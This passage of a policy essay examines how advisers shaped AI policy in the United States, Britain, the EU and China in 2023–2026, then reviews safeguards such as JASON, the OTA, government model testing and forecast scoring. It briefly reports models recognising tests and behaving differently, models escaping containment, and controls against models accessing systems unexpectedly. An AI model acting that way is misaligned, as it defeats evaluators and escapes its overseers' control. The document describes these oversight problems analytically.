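It is harder to say whose call mattered. Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that the order would have covered, and Sacks claimed to speak for the industry, though two of its leading firms had accepted the plan. Public opinion was against them. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figure may be too high, but other polls also found majorities worried about AI.

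On 2 June, 12 days after the postponement, Trump signed a weaker order. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan for 90-day reviews after objections from Sacks and company executives, who thought that was far too long in such a fast-moving field. On this evidence, Sacks changed the terms of the policy but delayed it only briefly. He offered no forecast about AI that anyone could check. His most persuasive argument was about falling behind a rival, similar to arguments made about Japan in the 1980s.

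The Brennan Center, a policy institute, doubted that the government could carry out the signed order. The administration had cut the staff of its main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third, and the order seemed to rely on the Treasury to fill the gap. Before the postponement, an industry source had asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in testing AI. The Treasury apparently got its role because Bessent, its secretary, had been the first senior official to take Mythos seriously.

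### Export controls on Anthropic

The weaker order asked companies to cooperate, but in the second week of June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its models. The letter led to the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, two of the company's leading models, and in effect created the kind of licensing system Sacks had warned against three weeks earlier. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about safety problems at Anthropic. Lutnick then went to the G7 summit to discuss how to widen access to advanced models again.

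By Calvert's reasoning, Amazon's complaint deserved extra attention because Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government restricted Anthropic's models. But Amazon also sells competing models, so it had conflicting interests.

The model's danger alone could explain the controls, but the government treated similar models differently. Kahn had already noted in May that officials scrutinized GPT-5.5 less than Mythos, though the two were almost equally capable. Some officials disliked Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said so in public. The company's quarrel with the Pentagon may therefore have influenced the decision as much as any technical finding. Published accounts do not show what Amazon told Bessent, so outsiders cannot judge how far the evidence justified the controls.

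Lutnick's standing changed quickly. According to Axios's unnamed sources, colleagues had seen him as out of favour because he strayed from the agreed message on television. After the letter, a senior official said Lutnick was "fixing a problem". Meanwhile, Cairncross and Bessent were arguing over whether the Treasury had become too involved.

People with technical knowledge were leaving. Krishnan left at the end of June, and Cairncross's head of policy was also planning to go. Chris Fall, who ran CAISI, resigned in July after three months without giving a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Cairncross had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. His office had 85 staff and few powers of its own. When Congress created it, critics warned that the director's influence would depend on having the president's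 confidence, as Frazier notes. Sacks no longer had a full-time White House job, but he had more effect with a telephone call than Cairncross had in the post that was supposed to coordinate cyber policy.

### "Hoax"

In early September, warnings by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spread through Washington. The hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode describing the reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later, on 14 September, Huang took a call from Trump while speaking at the podcast's conference, and Trump told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

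Sacks's friends had many opportunities to reach the president. David Friedberg, another host of the podcast, sat on the science council with Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen. Basu reported that a third host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was one possible candidate for a new post of AI czar.

Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump had always listened to "a variety of opinions" from experts in many subjects, and that his open line to technology leaders had helped widen the American lead. The events of 2026 partly support him. Trump's senior staff met Amodei while the government was in court against his company, and Bessent argued for oversight while Sacks argued against it. But Desai's example of openness was access for technology leaders, most of whom gain from lighter rules. Trump also heard the two sides at different times. Sacks made his case after officials had spent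 weeks negotiating the May order, when Bessent and Cairncross could not answer him.

The Cold War advisers whom Jost and colleagues studied often disagreed openly, but in the same room. A leader who hears many experts can still be swayed by whichever one speaks last.

### The accord

On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The six companies promised internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and reviews by their boards. The accord sets no dates and has no legal force.

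Trump had objected to regulation, not to safety measures themselves, so the accord did not reverse his position. Five weeks before the midterm elections, with voters worried about AI, a voluntary agreement let him respond without a new law. It also suited the companies, which could point to it when anyone proposed something stricter. Trump's preferences, public pressure and the companies' interests are enough to explain the accord, even if no adviser changed his mind about the technology.

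The influence of Wiles and Bessent may still explain why there was an accord at all. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that they had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews. By then, these had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An earlier article by Curi, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, said that the White House had completed a framework for the reviews but had not published it. Participating companies therefore had to follow a procedure that outside experts could not examine. The administration was also debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Sacks opposed the idea on the record, telling G20 ministers that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

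Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who directs the government's personnel office, argues that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary regulation. A company that misleads investors about its safety work does take a legal risk, but securities law protects shareholders, and most people a dangerous model might hurt are not shareholders. Auditors also need standards to check against, and these did not yet exist when the companies signed.

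### A divided task force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took charge while remaining director of national intelligence. As *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out, this put the country's spy chief at the head of domestic technology policy. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Kupor became a vice-chair, along with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research.

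Trump had reportedly turned down Bessent, the best-known supporter of oversight, for the post of AI czar. *Trump Nixes Bessent As AI Czar, Now the Hunt Continues* (Clark, 2026) is the source for this account, which needs some caution because the article appeared on the conservative site RedState. If the account is right, Trump was choosing advisers partly by their views, so their later agreement with him would not show that they had influenced him. But he did put Bessent on the task force, and a president who wanted only one opinion would probably not have done that.

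According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles favoured some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that rules would slow companies down or reduce competition. But in May, unnamed officials had told Politico that Michael and Hegseth were "AI hawks" who feared too little regulation. Michael may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted strict control over dangerous models and light rules otherwise. Reporters' labels for the factions are probably less reliable than they look.

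Kupor said on the record that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that had unintended consequences. Buchanan had defended the Biden administration's lack of plans in a similar way, although he expected AGI soon and Kupor made no such forecast. Officials with different beliefs about AI can thus both conclude that it is too early to legislate. Kupor also said Trump had clearly instructed that nothing should hold up innovation and that America had to stay ahead. Trump had therefore partly settled the question on which the task force had 120 days to advise him. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one of the group's aims was to prevent "overregulation".

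The task force's leaders are mostly lawyers and business people, so they need technical advice from elsewhere. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on AI's risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report was to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

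Sacks, who spent a year dismissing such fears, co-chairs the council that will write the report. For the reason Calvert gave, a finding of serious risks will carry unusual weight, but readers will learn little from a reassuring report. The council has outside members, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on minutes and open meetings apply to it. They probably don't apply to the task force, which consists of officials.

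### New staff, same policy

Republicans lost control of Congress on 3 November. Two days later Wiles resigned, and Trump named Miller, an immigration hardliner, to replace her. Pantazi, Caputo and Walker (2026), in *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*, cite unnamed sources who said Trump blamed her for the defeat. AI does not appear to have been a reason for her departure. Wiles had often been the last person Trump consulted before a major decision.

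Accounts differ on how much she worked on AI. Axios wrote in June that she was not usually involved in it day to day. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, written after her departure, calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months, starting around the time Sacks left. Cairncross also left later in November. Miller had reportedly argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) gives a different reason for his departure, that he wanted to leave Trump time to get a successor confirmed before the Democrats took over the Senate in January. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, temporarily replaced him.

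If Wiles had been holding the policy together, it should have changed when she left. Trump's statements that month were mixed, as they had been before. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The accord, which relies on companies to supervise themselves, is consistent with both remarks.

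On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for their promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

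The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In September Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax, but by December his task force was asking companies to guard against models acting outside their makers' control. The statement also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials and the companies gave that reassurance jointly, though few readers could check it.

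Wiles's departure does not seem to have slowed the accord, which suggests that it did not depend on her, or at least no longer did. But a month is a short test, and Bessent and Clayton were still in office. The accord did not depend on the new forecasts either. On 10 November, three weeks before the task force met the companies, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates for superhuman AI much earlier, but the deadlines only put dates on promises made in September. Those forecasts will probably get their first real chance to influence policy in February 2027, when the task force's 120 days run out.

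## The same technology in Britain, the European Union and China

Most leading AI companies are American, so the US government can regulate them directly. Britain and the European Union (EU) have to deal with them from abroad, and China has to compete with them while American law limits the chips it can buy. All three governments saw the same models improve between 2023 and 2026, but they listened to different advisers. They differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the advisers' influence, but it can show whether governments with different advisers made different choices.

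### Britain's taskforce

In March 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government committed an initial £100 million in April and expected the first pilots in public services within six months, according to a UK government press release.

That same month Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning that "God-like AI" could cause "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted companies to slow the race to AGI, spend more on alignment research and accept some government oversight. His argument implies a fairly short timeline, since slowing the race would not be urgent if AGI were fifty years away.

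In June Sunak made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to him and the technology secretary. By then the taskforce's work had changed, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus and reported that companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models.

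The government had already announced the taskforce a month before the essay appeared. Hogarth may have helped shift its focus from public services to safety, but Sunak had other reasons to make that change. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. In late May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and days later all three signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak may have picked Hogarth because he had already decided to focus on safety.

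In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained its chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials had spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

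### One adviser, two prime ministers

Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First, was a key organiser of the summit, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). In a television interview in June 2023 he said that the models he expected within two years could be dangerous enough to kill many people. He later complained that the headlines had lost the nuance.

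After Labour won the 2024 election, Clifford also advised the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, whose priority was economic growth. In January 2025 the government published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. It made 50 recommendations, including creating special zones for data centres and expanding the public computing capacity available to AI researchers twentyfold by 2030.

Clifford had therefore helped one prime minister organise a summit on AI's dangers and helped the next spread AI through the economy. His views need not have changed, because the two prime ministers gave him different jobs, and someone who expects powerful AI soon has reason both to test it and to want his country to profit from it.

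In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the government was renaming the institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The timing suggests that ministers also wanted to stay close to Washington, though that is only an inference. Nothing suggests that an adviser's forecast had changed.

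Clifford left in July 2025 for personal reasons, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, replaced him. She had led governance work at OpenAI and co-written papers on regulating the most advanced models and testing them for extreme risks, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* describes her job as helping the country gain from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects. She reported directly to Starmer and Kyle and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025).

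Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by July 2026, set up another AI taskforce that month under Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calling AI "likely the most significant technology in human history", but the taskforce's job is to improve public services and raise growth. The announcement contains no AGI forecast and does not mention Leung. Burnham also moved the AI Security Institute into his office's department when he abolished the science ministry that had run it.

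Both taskforces were modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and both chairs had direct access to the prime minister. The first concentrated on the dangers of AI, while the second promotes its use. An adviser's access is therefore a poor guide to which policy will follow.

### The source of von der Leyen's forecast

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

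She was arguing for a more flexible budget. According to the speech, which the business group EACCNY reprinted, the EU had allocated 90% of the money in advance under a plan it designed in 2019 and 2020. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also supported her argument, so she would almost certainly have wanted the flexibility without any forecast about AI.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked in a freedom of information request what the forecast was based on. According to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025), the Commission eventually produced statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three would profit if governments believed these statements.

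In November 2025, 73 scientists sent a letter asking her to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and within a week more than 200 people had signed it. The signatories dismiss the executives' words as marketing, driven by "profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof" (quoted in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

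The scientists were right to object to how she reached the forecast, because she relied on three interested parties for a claim that independent researchers could have examined. But no forecast of a new technology can be formally proven, and Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to call right or wrong, but a government that planned for rapid progress in 2026 was better prepared than one that dismissed the idea.

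Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such speculation shapes policy. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap towards AGI, and the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The two critics point out that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But the Commission published the plan a month before the speech, and governments may want data centres for ordinary uses of AI or to depend less on American companies.

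Von der Leyen relied on company executives again in September 2026, this time as a reason for caution. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* that she cited the executives' view that it was time to slow work on models that improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added. By Calvert's reasoning, the executives' warning deserved more weight than their earlier enthusiasm. But a slowdown could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Cori Crider, head of the Future of Tech Institute, complained that the speech had copied Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" almost wholesale.

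So far the resulting policy is a promise, made in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. Von der Leyen also said that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced models to benefit from them. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence.

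### The Commission's own experts

The Commission also has seven chief scientific advisers, who advise all the commissioners. On 16 November 2026 they and the EU's ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They said AI is developing exceptionally fast and argued that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. Their abstract gives no date for AGI. They would let low-risk uses spread faster but require stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous systems. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, which von der Leyen could not do in 2025.

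The advisers opposed weakening existing law, but the EU had already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in July. Predictions of AGI cannot explain the Act's origins, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models in 2023, after ChatGPT drew wide attention to such models.

A separate panel of 60 independent experts has helped enforce those rules since June 2026. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel met the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 October. It then contributed questions that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). This is the clearest sign of scientists' influence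 on EU policy, although it affected what officials asked companies and not the president's strategy.

Other experts told the Commission to build more. More than 100 of them, including AI developers and investors, advised that the next one or two years could be decisive and that computing power and energy were the most urgent needs (European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026)). Negele, Juijn and colleagues wrote in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They found that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They urged von der Leyen to commission a report on preparing for AGI.

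In 2026, von der Leyen chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the engineering company Siemens, as her envoy for industrial AI. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, reports that 41 members of the European Parliament raised concerns. The appointment fits a policy of using AI in factories, where Europe already has strong companies.

### What Chinese leaders hear

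Outsiders have to infer what Chinese leaders believe about AGI from published texts. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, regularly invites experts to lecture at study sessions. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI in October 2018, as did Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025.

State media described Xi Jinping's remarks at these sessions in detail but said little about the lectures, so outsiders don't know whether either scientist gave a timeline. The party also chooses the subject and the speaker. When Gao lectured, the government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was already more than a year old. The sessions show which subjects Xi wants officials to take seriously, but they are poor evidence that a scientist changed Xi's mind.

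In April 2025 Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance in chips and software, and the practical use of AI. That August China's government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 863 programme of 1986 had also backed strategic technologies, but AI Plus mainly aims to get people and companies to use AI.

Analysts disagree about whether this is consistent with the race to AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission feared and Sullivan doubts. Those who suspect a race can cite an April 2023 meeting at which the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that already existed. They can also note that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders in February 2025.

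The plan's targets are weak evidence for Sullivan's view, because a country short of the best chips would have good reason to promote adoption whether its leaders expected AGI in 2028 or 2050. A secret government effort to gather chips for one laboratory would be much better evidence of a race, but outsiders would probably not see it.

### Trump and Xi on human control

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

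Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that their positions differed in much the same way as in September. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. China's broader account was that the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work.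 Bessent favoured oversight, so he had some reason to present the talks as a success.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the agreement in its written account. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but there is less evidence that both sides accepted it.

Xi's position does not show when he expects AGI either. A leader might want human control because he expects AGI soon, because today's military systems make mistakes, or because his party wants to control everything important. Calling for caution also has little downside for China while its rival is ahead, since a slowdown would help China catch up.

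### Advisers or circumstances

| Decision | How well advisers explain it | How well industry and rivalry explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain builds a state testing team (2023) | Well: Hogarth and Clifford both worked on it | Partly: Britain had many AI researchers and wanted a diplomatic role |
| Britain turns to adoption (2025–26) | Poorly: Clifford had worked on safety too | Well: it needed growth, and its best-known AI laboratory belonged to Google |
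| Von der Leyen calls for slower progress (2026) | Well: she cited company executives | Partly: Europe had little to lose from a slowdown |
| China promotes adoption (2025) | Unknown: the advice is secret | Well: it had many factories and too few of the best chips |

Industry and rivalry explain the direction of policy better than advisers do. By 2026 all three governments wanted to spread AI through their economies, even though a former chief scientist chaired the British taskforce, von der Leyen quoted American executives, and nobody outside China knew what Xi's advisers had told him. None of the three was clearly ahead in building the most advanced models, so using AI was an obvious way to benefit from it. The British and European cases are not fully independent, because the same companies lobbied both.

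Advisers seem to have mattered most in Britain's decision to set up its testing institute. France also had strong AI researchers and companies, but did not set up an institute until early 2025. The British decision was easy to influence because £100 million is little money for a government and no large British company stood to lose. The institute has still lasted through the Sunak, Starmer and Burnham governments, and it tested GPT-5.5 in 2026.

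## Safeguards against bad or interested advice

Britain set up its testing institute so that ministers would not have to take a company's word for what its AI models can do. Governments have also protected themselves from mistaken or interested advisers by hiring outside reviewers, hearing rival experts, asking for probabilities, deciding their responses in advance and making advisers disclose what they own. Most of these methods work only if the leader wants an honest answer.

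### JASON

JASON is a group of 30 to 60 scientists, mainly physicists, who have advised the American government since 1960, usually by working together each summer. About half of their work is secret. Existing members choose new ones, so officials cannot fill the group with people who agree with them.

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson, a member of the JASON advisory group, heard a senior Pentagon official recommend using "a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. The National Interest's *In 1966, the Pentagon Studied Whether Nuking Vietnam Would Win the War* reports that some military planners hoped "a few nukes" would permanently close the mountain passes on North Vietnam's supply route. JASON could pick its own subjects, so Dyson and three colleagues spent that summer studying whether nuclear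 weapons would help. They concluded that the weapons would do little against scattered forces, and that nuclear retaliation might leave the Americans unable to fight in Vietnam at all.

Deitchman, who worked at the institute that supported JASON's summer study, says in *An Insider’s Account* that, as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the report. This is a colleague's memory, and President Lyndon Johnson had many other reasons to avoid nuclear war. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning" and that he had ethical reasons for taking part, which the group left out of the report. So even reviewers with no money at stake can have strong views that their readers cannot see.

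Independent reviewers can also misjudge a technology. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), written for the Pentagon, found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" and expected recent advances in AI to affect AGI only modestly. It added that most computer scientists thought claims of existential threats "at best uninformed". Five months later, Google researchers published the design on which GPT-3 and its successors depend. JASON had heard mostly from academics, few of whom had a financial reason to exaggerate. Its assessment of reliability was more accurate, warning that engineers had little understanding of how neural networks fail.

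The group has also lost sponsors because of its independence. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding JASON after its members refused to let the agency choose three new members. The Pentagon ended its contract with the group in 2019, and the Energy Department supported the group until the Pentagon resumed its funding.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 a senator complained that congressional committees relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress created its own reviewer, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its board had six members from each party, divided equally between the House and Senate. The office's reports set out options without recommending any, which fits Pielke's description of an honest broker.

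The office's best-known quarrel was over Reagan's missile shield. It commissioned *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* from the physicist Ashton Carter (1984), later secretary of defense. He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. Carter had full access to secret studies but found he could make his case without them, because the weapons' important features depended on well-known physics.

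One of his arguments was that the Soviet Union could redesign its missiles to cut most of the time available to shoot them down. Beam weapons would have to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, which burned for about five minutes in the largest Soviet type. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile carrying a quarter less payload could finish burning in under a minute, inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach.

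The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, published the same year, suggested that politics might have influenced the office's work and that the office might have compromised national security. It reported that Senator Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Scientists from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos disputed the accuracy of Carter's paper. The office's director then asked three analysts to review Carter's paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation objected that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The American Physical Society's later report and the programme's failure to deploy anything support Carter.

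The office was right, but it had little influence. Carter's paper came out 13 months after Reagan's speech, and Congress went on to pay for the programme. The office advised legislators, and the president had no duty to read its work.

In 1995 a new Republican majority eliminated funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), a New York Times article, reported that the office had won wide praise for impartial advice. Ron Packard, the congressman who led the effort to close it, said it had "done a good job", but he argued that other agencies duplicated its work and that Congress needed to shrink its own budget. Critics also complained that its studies often arrived after Congress had decided, since a full assessment could take 18 months or more.

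Some Republicans still resented the missile defence paper. Senator Jesse Helms had called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. The dispute probably weakened support for the office, but budget cuts better explain its closure, because they came 11 years after the paper and hit other parts of Congress too. The office's last full budget was $21.3 million, less than a thousandth of what the government had spent on Reagan's shield. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that had investigated Teller's letters, now does some of the same work, and published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

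### Testing the models

A government can test an AI model before the public gets it. The American testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do this with models that companies voluntarily share with them. They might ask a model to break into a simulated computer network and count how often it succeeds.

If a model succeeds at a task in testing, it has the ability, but failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 5% of its attempts. Testers who let it try 20 times have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing only failures, while a criminal who lets it try 100 times is almost certain to get in. Testers may also give the model poor instructions or tools, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently.

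Government testers are useful partly because published tests become less informative over time. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43% on a test of expert knowledge in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to human experts. By then the test could barely separate the best models. The questions may also have been in the models' training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options on that test, GPT-4 filled in the missing text correctly 57% of the time. OpenAI paid for another test, of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems without the knowledge of the mathematicians who wrote them. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to support testers outside the companies who use secret questions and replace them often.

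No test can show when AGI will arrive. Models are often excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, so a system that beats people in 80% of subjects may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20%. A series of tests can show how fast models are improving, but anyone who forecasts from the results has to assume that the trend will continue and that the tests measure what matters.

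Tests can settle a dispute about what current models can do, as they did when the British institute found GPT-5.5 nearly as capable as Mythos. But officials still decide what to do with the result, and the American government then treated the two models quite differently. The British institute and CAISI both depend on the companies' cooperation, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves the president.

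### Rival advisers with equal access

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system in which a president hears advisers argue for competing views. He thought it would work only if the advisers had comparable information, staff and skill, the president took part, and there was time for a real debate. A senior aide would manage the process instead of promoting a policy, helping the weaker side prepare its case and bringing in new people if everyone agreed too quickly.

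Churchill came close to hearing opposing advisers on equal terms in June 1943, when Jones and Lindemann argued in front of him about the German rocket and Jones won. Truman did not, because Strauss could reach him privately while the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb sent a written report. In May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump by telephone to stop an order that, according to The Daily Beast, officials had spent months preparing.

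These cases suggest that equal access helps, but three meetings are too few to prove it, and Jones also had the best evidence. Multiple advocacy can also mislead a leader, who may hear one adviser forecast AGI in 2028 and another in 2060 and plan for 2044, which neither adviser predicted. The debate covers only the options that somebody argues for. Truman heard both sides but never considered a ban on testing the hydrogen bomb, because nobody pressed for one. The aide who runs the process often wants to win the argument too.

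### Scoring written forecasts

An adviser who has to write down a probability cannot later claim to have meant something else, and a leader can score the forecast. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 60% scores 0.16 and 0.36 in the same cases.

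Under this rule an adviser does best by being honest. If he believes the chance is q but reports p, his expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

An adviser scored on the squared error of his forecasts gets his best expected score by reporting the probability he believes. If he thinks the chance is 60% but says 90% to sound decisive, he makes his expected score worse by 0.3², or 0.09. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, an adviser who is free to name any number always gains by exaggerating a little.

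Scoring forecasts restrains an adviser only if the adviser cares more about the score than about the decision. Since AGI will provide only one outcome to score, Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

A forecast can also come true because people acted on it. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and the industry began to plan around his trend. He later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He would score well as a forecaster even though chip companies were working to make his forecast come true.

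According to Sarma and colleagues, leaders have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how their own decisions would change the outcome. They recommend conditional forecasts, in which an adviser might estimate that China has a 30% chance of building AGI by 2030 without export controls and 20% with them. Leaders can use that comparison, but nobody can fully check its accuracy, because only one of the two policies will happen.

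### Commitments fixed in advance

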